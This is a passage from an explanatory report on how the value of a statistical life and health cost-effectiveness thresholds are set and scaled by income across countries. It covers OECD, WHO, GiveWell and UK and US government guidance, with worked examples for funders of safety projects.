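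In their full list of countries, future income is worth between 21 and 25 times annual income. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe later simplified the bound to 20 times income per person, which Verguet and colleagues also use as a floor. If the reference VSL is 160 times income and the elasticity is 1.5, this floor takes effect only when the target country's income is less than one sixty-fourth of the reference income. It raises the VSL of the people Project A protects, whose income is one hundredth of the reference level, but would not raise the VSL of people whose income is one fiftieth of that level.

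### Few studies where the values matter most

A study of the people concerned would be better than any value transferred from another country, but few such studies exist. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe searched for research from the 172 countries that the World Bank had classed as low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. They found 26 studies that met their criteria, from only 15 countries, none of which is still low-income.

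Some of the studies are also hard to trust. People should be willing to pay more for a larger cut in risk, roughly in proportion to its size, but only ten of the 18 surveys tested this. Six of the ten found a significant difference in willingness to pay, though it was often smaller than proportionality would require. Samples were frequently unrepresentative. In studies that reported personal income, the sample's average ranged from 29 to 290 percent of the country's income per person.

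Robinson and colleagues set aside 12 results that gave a VSL below 20 times national income per person or well above the American multiple of about 160. For each of the other 15, they calculated the income elasticity that would link it to the American VSL. These elasticities ranged from 1.1 to 2.6, with a mean of 1.5, which they preferred for poorer countries.

The estimated elasticity of 1.5 is above 1 partly because of how the results were chosen. A poorer country has a higher multiple than the United States only if the elasticity between them is below 1, so excluding high multiples also excludes low elasticities. This exclusion is reasonable, since it would be strange for very poor people to spend a larger share of their income on tiny cuts in risk than Americans do. But it means the estimate isn't independent evidence that the elasticity exceeds 1. Excluding multiples below 20 has the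 opposite effect, because it removes some very high elasticities.

Because of these doubts, Robinson and colleagues ask analysts to report results at three standard values, in addition to any others they use. Robinson and colleagues generally prefer the first, which starts from a US VSL of 160 times income and scales it with an elasticity of 1.5, subject to the floor. The other two are 100 and 160 times the target country's income, which is equivalent to scaling from an OECD value and a US value, respectively, with an elasticity of 1.

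| Income per person | Scaled at 1.5 | 100 times income | 160 times income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $21,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| $5,000 | $240,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| $10,000 | $670,000 | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| $25,000 | $2.7 million | $2.5 million | $4.0 million |

The highest of the three values is nearly eight times the lowest in the poorest country but only 1.6 times in the richest. Hospital defences that cost $200,000 per expected life saved would pass a cost-benefit test with all three values at an income of $5,000 and with none of them at $1,000. Between roughly $1,250 and $4,500, the result depends on which value the analyst uses.

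More direct evidence would have to come from poor people themselves. The research organisation IDinsight surveyed 1,820 low-income people in Ghana and Kenya, with support from GiveWell, and released its report in 2019. It asked them how much they valued their own safety, which is what a VSL measures, and also had them choose as policymakers would. The answers can differ. A farmer with an income of $1,250 a year may be able to spare only a few dollars to cut her own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and may still think that a government or donor should spend far more than that on her neighbours.

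### Market exchange rates and purchasing power

The income ratio in the formula also depends on the exchange rate used. Market rates convert a local income into the number of US dollars it could be exchanged for. Purchasing-power rates adjust for lower local prices and express income in international dollars, each of which buys about what one dollar buys in the United States. In 2015, Malawi's income per person was $340 at market rates and $1,120 in international dollars, according to Robinson and colleagues. India's was $1,600 and $6,060, respectively.

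Suppose the American VSL is $10 million and American income is $56,000 at both market exchange rates and purchasing power parity. Malawi's income is then about 1/165 of the American level at market rates and exactly 1/50 at purchasing power parity. With an income elasticity of 1, Malawi's VSL is about $61,000 at market rates, or 200,000 international dollars. These are the same amount, because an international dollar's worth of goods costs about 30 American cents in Malawi.

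A funder can easily overstate a project's benefits by mixing ordinary and international dollars. If a donor pays $100,000 in ordinary dollars for each expected life saved in Malawi and compares that with a benefit of 200,000 international dollars, the project appears to be worth twice its cost. With both amounts in ordinary dollars, the benefits are only about 0.6 times the cost.

When the elasticity is not 1, the choice between market rates and purchasing power still affects the VSL after conversion to ordinary dollars. With an elasticity of 1.5, Malawi's VSL is about $4,700 using market rates and $8,600 using purchasing power. With an elasticity of 0.6, it is about $468,000 using market rates and $290,000 using purchasing power. In general, the purchasing-power VSL is the market-rate VSL times r^(ε − 1), where r is the ratio of the two income figures, here 3.3.

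Robinson and colleagues recommend using purchasing power parity because it better reflects what people can buy. Viscusi and Masterman use market exchange rates, which match the World Bank's income groups, and report that purchasing power parity would raise their average for low-income countries only from $107,000 to $127,000. That is a smaller increase than one would expect from the figures for Malawi.

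### What the OECD recommends

The OECD's new figures are based on much more data. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* collects more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries and uses about 2,400 of them, published or gathered between 2009 and 2023, for its recommended values. It combines wage studies with surveys. The average VSL is about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries, which the OECD groups together because it has too few studies to separate them.

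A chapter of the report, the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, gives the other averages in 2022 dollars: $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $7.1 million for OECD members as a whole. The European figure is almost as high as the American one even though Americans have considerably higher incomes, and the OECD thinks this is probably partly because of factors its data don't capture.

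The world average value of a statistical life was $5.5 million before any adjustment for income. The people in the studies were richer than most of humanity, and adjusting to the average person's income lowered the figure to $2.7 million. For a project that would lower everyone's risk equally, an analyst can multiply this figure by the expected number of lives saved instead of working through each country.

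Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) produced a similar average for the World Health Organization in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*. They calculated values for 182 member states from incomes adjusted for purchasing power, and the global average for 2024 was 3.76 million international dollars. They project that it will reach 9.77 million by 2100 as incomes grow, but warn that the projected incomes are uncertain and the values are extrapolations.

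The OECD recommends that analysts estimate a country's VSL by starting with the value for the smallest group the country belongs to and scaling it by GDP per person with an elasticity of 1. For Portugal, they should start from the EU figure rather than the one for all high-income countries. If the benefits come later, analysts should increase the VSL at the same rate as real income per person, then discount it to the present. The OECD advises against adjusting for age or type of risk. Cancer studies showed higher values, but the data were too mixed to support a specific premium.

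It also asks for a second calculation, with an elasticity of 0.5 for high-income countries and 1.5 for the rest. This lowers Luxembourg's VSL from $19.2 million to $12.1 million and Tanzania's from about $240,000 to about $127,000. Raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.5 cuts the VSL of a country with one fiftieth of the reference income by a factor of seven. Tanzania's VSL only roughly halves because the OECD scales it from a group whose average income is about three and a half times Tanzania's.

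Starting from income groups creates a jump in the VSL at the boundary between them. A country with a GDP of $13,485 per person would have a VSL of $1.7 million if the OECD counted it as high-income and $1.1 million if it didn't. The report suggests smoothing the jump, for example by using the average of $1.4 million. Otherwise, reclassifying the country as high-income could raise the measured benefits of a hospital security project there by more than half.

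For policies that affect several countries, the OECD uses each country's own VSL by default. It accepts a common value in some cases, such as policies shared by EU members or pollution that crosses borders. It suggests that a common EU value could give every country equal weight, which would raise the figure from $8.4 million to $8.7 million. Joint European rules on testing AI models would fit the exception for shared EU policies fairly well.

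### Official national values

Governments' published VSLs often differ from what the transfer formula predicts. By the mid-2010s, American agencies used similar figures, based mostly on wage studies. The health department used $9.3 million in 2014 dollars, with a range of $4.4 million to $14.2 million, and the transport department used $9.6 million in 2015 dollars. The Environmental Protection Agency's figure was $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or between $9 million and $10 million in 2015 after updating for prices and incomes. Hammitt and Robinson noted in 2011 that these agencies applied one average VSL to all Americans, rich or poor, and adjusted it only for income growth over time.

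Viscusi and Masterman report that Britain's transport department valued a statistical life at about $2.3 million in 2015 and that Australia used about $2.7 million in 2014, both in 2015 dollars. By scaling values between countries, they estimate $7.4 million for Britain and $10.3 million for Australia. For Colombia, their estimate of $1.2 million is close to the official 2008 figure of $1.1 million.

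Income can't explain the British and Australian figures. Getting from the American VSL to Britain's official one would take an elasticity of more than 5, which is higher than any estimate in these studies. No positive elasticity would work for Australia, because its income per person was slightly above the American level. The figures also depend on which studies each government trusted and when it last revised its number, so a funder should look up the current ones. With the official values of 2014 and 2015, a project protecting Americans would have had a benefit-cost ratio about three and a half times that of the same project protecting Australians at the same cost.

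## Weighting gains and costs by income

An income-scaled value of life estimates what people would pay for their own safety. Whether a funder should use it to decide whom to protect depends mostly on who is paying.

In the low-income country from the last section, income is $1,250 per person. At an elasticity of 1.5, people there would pay $2.83 for a 1-in-10,000 cut in their risk of death. If the health ministry can buy that cut with better hospital defences for $20 per person, or $200,000 per expected life saved, and funds it through a tax, each person gives up $20 worth of food, schooling or medicine for something they value at $2.83. The benefit-cost ratio using the income-scaled value is 0.14, so the ministry drops the project.

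With a common value of $10 million, the same cut in risk is worth $1,000 per person and the ratio of benefits to costs is 50. The ministry would go ahead even if the defences cost $900 per person, or 72 percent of a year's income. The main argument for income-scaled values is that, if the people protected also pay, using a higher value makes them buy more safety than they want and leaves them less money for everything else.

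Now suppose a foreign foundation pays the $20. Nobody in the country gives up food or schooling to cover it, so the argument about household budgets no longer applies, though the $2.83 still reflects how little money people have. If the foundation could buy the same cut in risk at the same price in a country with an income of $62,500, the ratio there would be 50, and the foundation would choose that country because its people are richer.

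### The dispute over the 1995 climate report

Governments argued over this in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was finishing its second major report. A chapter by the economist David Pearce and colleagues on the economic damage from climate change drew on studies that valued a statistical life at about $1.5 million in rich countries and at a tenth of that or less in poor ones.

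The Global Commons Institute, a small London campaign group led by Aubrey Meyer, organised opposition to the figures. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other governments rejecting the idea that the value of a life should depend on income. Delegates from developing countries then objected to the summary, which governments had to approve line by line.

Pearce and his colleagues replied that the figures measured what people would pay for a lower risk of death, not human worth. They refused to change the chapter or its numbers, but the summary did change. The approved version warned that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, and that life has a value beyond money.

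Pearce was right about what a VSL measures. But the chapter added up the damage for the whole world, and governments would use the total to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions. The figures were least suitable for this use because rich countries were expected to do much of the spending and many of the people at risk were poor.

In 1997, Pearce and two of his co-authors on the chapter, Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, published a way to correct such totals by giving more weight to losses suffered by poor people. They found that weighting could raise the estimate of global damage considerably, although some weightings lowered it.

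### How distributional weights work

The correction rests on the idea that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A distributional weight expresses this as a multiplier:

weight = (reference income ÷ own income)^η

Here η (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as income rises. If η is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If η is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone and every weight is 1. The weights are meant to make a dollar of benefit or cost represent the same amount of welfare, whoever receives or pays it (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective*, 2025).

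Multiplying the income-scaled VSL by the weight gives the weighted value of a life:

reference VSL × (own income ÷ reference income)^ε × (reference income ÷ own income)^η

The second ratio is the first one upside down, so the exponents subtract:

weighted value = reference VSL × (own income ÷ reference income)^(ε − η)

If η equals the income elasticity, ε, the exponent is 0 and every life has the reference VSL. If η is larger than ε, poorer people's lives count for more than richer people's, and if it is smaller they count for less. For people with one fiftieth of the reference income and a reference VSL of $10 million, the results are:

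| η | Weight on their dollars | Weighted value of a life at elasticity 1 | Weighted value at elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $200,000 | $28,000 |
| 1 | 50 | $10 million | $1.4 million |
| 1.3 | 162 | $32 million | $4.6 million |
| 1.5 | 354 | $71 million | $10 million |

Weights can also change which project ranks first. At an elasticity (ε) of 1.5, Project A ranked below Project B because ε was above the break-even of 1.30. With weights, ε − η replaces ε in that comparison, so any η above 0.2 puts A first again, provided the same funder pays for both projects.

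The formula in the model behind the VSL floor divides by the value of an extra dollar to the person at risk. Multiplying by the weight replaces this with the value of an extra dollar to someone on the reference income. The weighted values then differ almost entirely because of how much satisfaction people get from survival. If everyone gets the same satisfaction, ε equals η and the weighted values are equal. If richer people get more because they consume more, their lives still count for more after weighting.

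In this model ε can't be lower than η, because satisfaction never decreases as consumption rises. Yet most estimates of ε within the United States are about 0.5 to 0.7, while estimates of η are usually 1 or more. Either some of these estimates are wrong or the model leaves out something important, so analysts should be wary of the very large values for poorer people that result from combining a low ε with a high η.

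### Who pays

Costs need weights too. In a benefit-cost ratio, the weight multiplies the benefits to the people protected and also whatever they pay:

weighted ratio = (weight × VSL × lives saved) ÷ (weight × local cost + donor's cost)

This calculation assumes that the donor's money comes from people on the reference income, whose weight is 1. If local people pay the full cost, their weight multiplies both the gains and the costs, so it cancels out of the ratio. If the donor pays the full cost, the local weight multiplies only the gains and doesn't cancel.

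With ε and η both at 1.5, each person in the low-income country has a weight of 354, and the cut in risk that they value at $2.83 has a weighted value of $1,000. The hospital defences, which cost $20 per person, then come out as follows:

| Who pays | Weighted benefit per person | Weighted cost per person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people protected | $1,000 | $7,071 | 0.14 |
| The people protected pay $2 and a donor pays $18 | $1,000 | $725 | 1.4 |
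| The donor | $1,000 | $20 | 50 |

Without weights, the ratio is 0.14 in every row. With weights, the project passes if local people pay no more than about $2.78 each, slightly less than the $2.83 it is worth to each of them. That $2.83 still limits what the ministry can reasonably ask them to pay, but it no longer determines whether the project is worth a donor's money.

The choice of reference income does not affect this ratio if the analyst also weights all the costs, because changing the reference income multiplies every weight by the same number. An analyst who weights only the benefits is in effect assuming that everyone who pays has the reference income.

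### Government guidance

In Britain, HM Treasury's income weights use an η of 1.3 and compare a group's median income with the national median, after adjusting for household size and make-up. A group on half the national median gets a weight of 2.46. Analysts who use weights must present weighted and unweighted results together. The housing ministry, MHCLG, says in its appraisal guide that weights are most relevant to policies that benefit people on low incomes relatively more.

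The value of η is a judgement even within one government. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for η when it discounts future benefits, and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At these values, a group on half the median income has a weight of 2, 2.46 or 2.83. For people on one fiftieth of the median, the weight ranges from 50 to 354. But the British guidance counts only value to UK residents, so its weights compare British households and don't help a ministry compare a British patient with a foreign one.

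The United States adopted similar weights in November 2023 and soon dropped them. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulation, and Circular A-94, its guidance on other federal programmes, both used an η of 1.4. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not ...*, calculated the weights relative to a median household income of $75,000. The weight was 4.7 for a household on $25,000, 0.1 for one on $400,000 and 0.03 for one on $1 million. If median households paid for a policy that benefited only households on $25,000, it would pass a cost-benefit test with unweighted benefits of 22 percent of its cost.

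The draft of Circular A-4 did not exempt the value of a statistical life (VSL) from income weighting. Viscusi calculated that weighting the agencies' common VSL of about $12 million would have raised it to $55.9 million for people with incomes of $25,000 and lowered it to $320,000 for those with incomes of $1 million. In the final version, the budget office told agencies not to weight a common VSL, on the grounds that using the same value for everyone already amounts to weighting by income.

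By the formula above, a common value equals a weighted one only if ε equals η, so the budget office had to assume that the American income elasticity was also 1.4. Viscusi replies that most of the American evidence puts it below 1. At an elasticity of 0.6, the weighted value would be about $29 million for people on $25,000 and $3.1 million for those on $400,000. He concludes that either the weights were too steep or the office should have weighted lives as well.

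The weights still mattered for lifesaving rules under the final version, because agencies could apply them to the costs. Suppose people on $25,000 bear the whole cost of a safety rule that protects them, at $5 million per expected life saved. With a VSL of $12 million and no weights, the benefit-cost ratio is 2.4. Weighting the cost by 4.7 lowers it to 0.5. Without that weight, using a common VSL would favor making these households pay for safety they might well not want at that price.

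Viscusi's more basic objection is that economists can estimate how quickly extra money loses value for one person, but not whether a dollar gives that person more satisfaction than it gives somebody else. The weights assume that everyone has the same relationship between income and satisfaction. This is a weakness, but an analysis without weights also compares people. It gives everyone's dollars the same weight, which needs a justification too.

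All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter opposing the weights, and Viscusi predicted that any Republican or centrist Democratic administration would remove them. The revised Circular A-4 was withdrawn in January 2025, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. That April, Vought, as budget director, revoked the revised Circular A-94 and restored the 1992 version (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). The older versions of both circulars are now in force, and neither prescribes income weights.

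Some American agencies are also moving away from valuing health in money. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the illness and deaths that its air pollution rules prevent, while it considers other methods, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026).

### GiveWell's moral weights

A charity evaluator that compares malaria medicine with cash also needs to know how much a dollar is worth to people on different incomes. GiveWell (2025) answers with moral weights, which are units of value for different outcomes. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. The weights, last updated in July 2025, include:

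| Outcome | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 |
| Preventing a newborn's death | 84 |
| Preventing a five-year-old's death | 134 |
| Preventing a forty-year-old's death | 86 |
| Preventing the death of someone over 80 | 12 |

A project that prevents the deaths of 100 one-year-olds, at 127 units each, is worth 12,700 units before any other benefits. GiveWell uses the same weights whatever the recipients' income. Doubling consumption is worth one unit to someone living on $300 a year and to someone living on $1,250, so an extra dollar is worth about four times as much to the poorer person, as an η of 1 implies.

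GiveWell's weights can also be expressed as multiples of annual consumption. When η is 1 and the sums are small, one unit is worth about 0.69 of a year's consumption, so a forty-year-old's life is worth about 60 years of consumption and a five-year-old's about 93. GiveWell's approach therefore works like a VSL that rises in proportion to income, with a distributional weight that exactly cancels the rise. Its figure for adults is well below the standard values of 100 and 160 times income that Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe recommend.

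These numbers have changed a lot. In early 2019, when they came mainly from the personal judgements of GiveWell's staff, a child's death counted for 48 units and an adult's for 85. GiveWell raised both to 100 after the survey in Ghana and Kenya. It then asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages, and adjusted the figures to reflect their answers. GiveWell calls the result unsatisfactory because the figures rest on "a number of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments" without a clear rationale.

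According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, many respondents in the survey would not trade a life for any number of cash transfers, which raised doubts about whether their answers matched what they would do. GiveWell commissioned new studies in 2025.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reached a similar figure by a different method. It valued a DALY at $100,000 and treated this as equal to two natural-log units of income, or about 2.9 doublings. GiveWell uses 2.3 doublings for a year of disability, though that is not quite the same unit as a DALY.

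### A common value or cash

Viscusi opposes distributional weights but defends a common value for lives. He argues that when public money reduces a risk, the government should be willing to spend the same amount per expected life saved whatever the income of the people at risk. He calls this "equitable risk tradeoffs", and American agencies have followed it for the roughly four decades they have used the VSL. He would not extend the idea to houses, because he doubts that society wants to ignore differences in the value of property.

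The argument is strongest when a donor pays. A person's VSL depends on the value to them of an extra dollar because they would have to give up that dollar for safety. If a donor gives it up instead, what matters is the dollar's value to the donor, which is the same whoever the money protects. A donor who thinks that everybody's survival matters equally should then use one value for everyone. This holds even if poor people would pay no more for safety than they say. Income-scaled values can therefore be right for a ministry spending its own citizens' taxes and wrong for a foreign foundation buying the same hospital defences.

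One objection to using a common value of life is that it hides a transfer from the donor to the people protected, which would do more good as cash. Viscusi makes this argument about houses. With the 2023 weights, a $25,000 house owned by a household with an income of $25,000 would count as worth $116,400, and the government could spend up to that much to save it. If the government let the house be lost and paid the owner $70,700, the owner would be $45,700 better off than with the house, and taxpayers would spend $45,700 less.

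He doesn't apply this to lives, but the same reasoning works for small risks. The donor is spending $20 per person on a cut in risk that each recipient values at $2.83, so the recipients would rather have the $20. The weighted ratios also favour cash. A dollar in cash has a weight of 354, so a cash transfer has a weighted ratio of 354 before delivery costs, compared with 50 for the hospital defences. A donor who used weights but never compared the project with cash would approve it and miss an option seven times as good by the recipients' own standards.

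Supporters of a common value can answer that the funder often can't give people cash instead. A government's cybersecurity budget will not go to foreign households if the hospital project falls through, and a donor with a mandate to reduce risks from AI may have no power to hand out money. The realistic alternative is then a different safety project, and a common value is a reasonable way to choose between them. Supporters can also argue that people may underestimate small or unfamiliar risks, so their willingness to pay is a poor guide to what would benefit them. That may be true of risks from AI, but it is also easy to say about any project that the people it protects don't want.

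Households can't buy a hospital network's security for themselves, but this is a less convincing argument because the $2.83 is what the reduction in risk is worth to them, however it comes about.

Giving cash is better than funding a project only if the project costs more per life saved than the local VSL. Project A costs $5,000 per expected life saved, and the people it protects have a VSL of $10,000 even at an elasticity of 1.5, so they would rather have the project than its cost in cash. The hospital defences cost $200,000 per life saved, so cash is better at an elasticity of 1.5 and equally good at an elasticity of 1, where the local VSL is also $200,000. So a donor who could give cash instead needs an estimate of what poor people would pay for their own safety, even after deciding that their lives count equally.

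## Health thresholds tied to national income

Health ministries seldom ask what each patient would pay. They usually compare a treatment's extra cost per DALY averted or QALY gained with a set amount, the cost-effectiveness threshold, and fund the treatment if it costs less. Woods, Revill and colleagues (2016), in *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds*, give the example of a health system with a threshold of $1,000 per QALY and a new treatment that costs $100 per QALY. Each $1,000 moved to the treatment gains ten QALYs and loses one elsewhere in the system. In general:

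net health gain = health gained − (cost ÷ threshold)

The formula holds only if the threshold measures what the health system gives up when it spends money, and most commonly used thresholds do not measure this.

### One to three times GDP per head

The most widely used threshold goes back to 2001, when a World Health Organization (WHO) commission estimated the economic value of a year of healthy life and suggested that spending up to that value to gain such a year was reasonable. In 2005, the WHO-CHOICE project turned this idea into a rule. A treatment is "very cost-effective" if it averts a DALY for less than a country's average income per person, and "cost-effective" if it does so for up to three times that amount.

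WHO's GDP-based rule spread quickly, probably because anyone can look up a country's GDP. *Use and Misuse of Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Thresholds in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Leech, Kim and colleagues, 2018) found that 250 of 381 studies published between 2000 and 2015 cited it. *Comparison of Economic Evaluation Methods Across Low‐income, Middle‐income and High‐income Countries* covers a sample in which only 8 percent of the rich-country studies that mentioned any threshold referred to WHO's, compared with almost 90 percent elsewhere.

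A threshold per healthy year also implies a maximum price for saving a life. Kvizhinadze, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *How much might a society spend on life-saving interventions at different ages*, calculated this maximum for New Zealand using a threshold equal to GDP per head, about $30,000. They multiplied the threshold by the healthy years a survivor could expect, discounted at 3 percent a year, and subtracted the survivor's future health care costs. The maximum was $880,000 for a child, $540,000 for a 50-year-old and $158,000 for an 80-year-old. The figure for a child is about 29 times GDP per head, far below the standard VSLs of 100 and 160 times income. Even a threshold of three times GDP per head would give a maximum of less than 90 times GDP per head.

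WHO's own staff warned in *Cost–effectiveness thresholds* (Bertram, Lauer and colleagues, 2016) that the rule was only ever a general guide to value for money, and that no fixed threshold should decide funding alone. Their main objection is that a treatment can pass the test and still be unaffordable. In Peru, the breast cancer drug trastuzumab cost less than three times GDP per head for each DALY averted, but adding it would have cost more than the country's entire budget for breast cancer treatment. In the United States, 83 percent of hepatitis C patients would have qualified for the drug sofosbuvir at a threshold of $100,000, and treating them all would have raised national spending on medicines by 4 percent.

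Sellers can also set their prices to just meet a published threshold, and Bertram and colleagues warn that interested parties may adjust their cost-effectiveness estimates until they pass. Poland set its threshold by law at three times GDP per head in 2012, and it appears to pay more than the European Union average for some products. Thailand set a lower threshold of 0.8 times GDP per head and used it to negotiate a 72 percent cut in the price of the HIV drug tenofovir.

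### What a health system gives up

Woods and colleagues, economists at the University of York, make a more basic objection. They say a threshold could represent either v, the amount of other consumption people would give up for a year of healthy life, or k, the amount the health system currently spends to produce one more such year. The GDP rule is an estimate of v, but a ministry with a limited budget needs k, because money for a new treatment has to come out of other care.

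In a country with a GDP of $1,000 per head, the GDP rule would count a treatment that costs $2,000 per DALY averted as cost-effective. But if the country's health system averts a DALY for every extra $500 it spends, the same $2,000 would avert four DALYs elsewhere. Paying for the treatment out of the existing health budget would then cause a net loss of three healthy years.

The best early estimate of k came from England, where Claxton and colleagues compared mortality across local areas that spent different amounts on the same diseases. After adjusting for quality of life, they estimated that an extra QALY cost £12,936. Few poor countries have the data to repeat this, so the York group tried two shortcuts.

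Woods and colleagues scaled the English figure to other countries by income, using the VSL transfer formula with k in place of the VSL. They tried income elasticities of 1, 1.5 and 2, and a version with 0.7 for high-income countries and 2.5 for the rest. Some of their results, in 2013 dollars at market exchange rates, are:

| Country | GDP per head | Threshold per QALY | Share of GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
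| Malawi | $226 | $3 to $116 | 1 to 51 percent |
| Indonesia | $3,475 | $472 to $1,786 | 14 to 51 percent |
| Chile | $15,732 | $4,896 to $9,436 | 31 to 60 percent |
| United States | $53,042 | $24,283 to $40,112 | 46 to 75 percent |
| Norway | $100,819 | $43,211 to $93,736 | 43 to 93 percent |

At an elasticity of 1, every country's threshold is about 51 percent of its GDP per head, which is the British share at purchasing-power rates. Above 1, the share rises with income.

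The method assumes that k is the same fraction of v everywhere, which Woods and colleagues doubt. Poor countries find it hard to raise taxes, which keeps their health budgets small and k low, while foreign aid raises k. The only local evidence Woods and colleagues cite for Malawi suggested a threshold of no more than $150, which is compatible with their range but doesn't narrow it.

The second shortcut uses data from many countries. *Cost per DALY averted thresholds for low- and middle-income countries* (Ochalek, Lomas and Claxton, 2015) starts from published estimates of how much mortality falls when a country spends more on health. It converts the deaths into DALYs using each country's population, diseases and spending. If a country spends $500 million a year on health, and 1 percent more would avert 20,000 DALYs, its threshold is $5 million ÷ 20,000, or $250 per DALY. The effect of spending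 on mortality is difficult to estimate because countries differ in many other ways and poor health can itself cause higher spending.

Ochalek and colleagues found that thresholds tend to be below one times GDP per head, and they conclude that many recommendations based on the WHO rule are "likely to do more harm than good". *What next after GDP-based cost-effectiveness thresholds?* puts the average from both York studies at roughly half of GDP per head, with a wide range. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Woods and colleagues' elasticity of 1 gives every country the British ratio, which is about half. The important result for a ministry is that both studies put the threshold well below the WHO range.

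### Why a constant threshold goes out of date

As a country gets richer and its health system pays for more of the cheap, effective care, averting one more DALY costs more. A threshold that is right today will then be too low in ten years, and an analyst who keeps it constant will reject some long-running projects that would do more good than harm.

In *Accounting for country- and time-specific values in the economic evaluation*, Lomas, Claxton and Ochalek (2021) projected k for 97 low- and middle-income countries up to 2040. In Bangladesh, where they expected fast growth, k rises from $142 per DALY in 2015 to $443 in 2040. In Yemen, where they expected almost none, it rises from $241 to $286.

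They then tested a hypothetical project that runs from 2015 to 2040, costs $25 per person each year and averts 0.1 DALYs, or $250 per DALY. In Bangladesh, each person treated in 2015 means a net loss of health, because the same $25 would avert 0.18 DALYs elsewhere in the health system. By 2040, it would avert only 0.06 elsewhere. The project starts to produce a net gain in 2027. The early losses outweigh the later gains over the whole period, but a ministry that started the project in 2027 would gain health from the first year. With a constant threshold of $142 per DALY, the project would appear to lose health every year.

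The project produces a net health gain in 74 percent of all the countries with a constant threshold and in 81 percent with the projected ones. Among low-income countries, the share rises from 25 to 42 percent. These figures depend on growth forecasts, and Lomas and colleagues say that the uncertainty is probably considerable. Other groups have also begun to include growth in their estimates. *Updated Cost-Effectiveness Threshold Estimates For 174 Countries* (Pichon-Riviere, Drummond and colleagues, 2025) uses the International Monetary Fund's five-year GDP forecasts.

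### Fixed thresholds in the United States and Britain

Rich countries tend to use round-number thresholds that stay the same for decades. American analysts have conventionally used $50,000 to $100,000 per QALY. Woods and colleagues estimate that an extra QALY costs the American health system $24,283 to $40,112, so even the bottom of the conventional range is probably too high for a funder with a fixed budget.

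In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses new medicines for the National Health Service (NHS). For over two decades, its cost-effectiveness threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). According to Bertram and colleagues, that range fell from 1.18 to 1.76 times British GDP per head in 2000 to 0.70 to 1.04 times in 2015. The range came from NICE's early decisions, and no one had measured how much health the NHS was giving up elsewhere to pay for new medicines.

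NICE (2025) announced in December 2025 that the government would raise the threshold range, which is now £25,000 to £35,000. The change took effect on 31 March 2026 as part of a partnership with the United States that also exempts British medicines from American tariffs for at least three years, according to the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026). The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* gives ministers a limited power to set the threshold themselves.

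NICE evaluates roughly 70 treatments a year and already recommends 91 percent of them. It expects to approve three to five more medicines a year. The new range applies only to medicines and technologies in its standard appraisals. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, NICE can use a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000.

Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, object that the evidence supported lowering the threshold. Several studies put the cost of an extra QALY in the NHS at about £13,000. At that rate, spending £1 million on a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY gains 33 QALYs but gives up 77 elsewhere in the NHS. They cite an estimate that spending £1 billion a year more on new medicines would lead to the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs and 4,500 lives a year. The £13,000 figure implies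 a smaller loss of about 77,000 QALYs.

They also reject the argument that the range should have risen with inflation. The health the NHS gives up to fund a new treatment depends on which services it cuts and who needed them, which a price index doesn't measure.

The government argues that higher prices will bring investment and earlier access to new medicines. NICE's chief executive adds that in a tax-funded service the government should decide how much to spend. That is a good argument about the size of the health budget, but a poor one for paying more per QALY out of an unchanged budget, because some patients would then lose care, and their losses count as much as other patients' gains.

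### From a yes or no to a ranking

Within a single budget, a threshold only determines which projects pass. A project passes if the ratio of the threshold to its cost per DALY is above 1. Comparing these ratios across countries causes problems for a funder because each country has its own threshold.

Two projects might give children malaria medicine, one in Uganda at $100 per DALY averted and one in Kenya at $300. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of introducing subsidised malaria rapid diagnostic tests* averages the York group's thresholds to $115 per DALY averted for Uganda and $630 for Kenya.

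| | Uganda | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per DALY averted | $100 | $300 |
| National threshold | $115 | $630 |
| Threshold ÷ cost | 1.15 | 2.1 |
| DALYs averted by $1 million | 10,000 | 3,333 |
| DALYs given up if the ministry pays | 8,696 | 1,587 |
| Net DALYs averted if the ministry pays | 1,304 | 1,746 |

Both projects meet their country's threshold. Uganda's project costs less per DALY, but Kenya's has the lower ratio of cost per DALY to threshold. Kenya's threshold is 5.5 times Uganda's, so Uganda's project would rank first by this ratio only if it were more than 5.5 times cheaper per DALY.

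The ratio is a benefit-cost ratio in which each DALY is worth the national threshold. Since the threshold rises with income, this is the income-scaled rule applied to healthy years instead of lives. Woods and colleagues calculate thresholds with the same formula as that rule, so their version matches it exactly. The GDP rule values a DALY at the same multiple of income everywhere, which is equivalent to an elasticity of 1.

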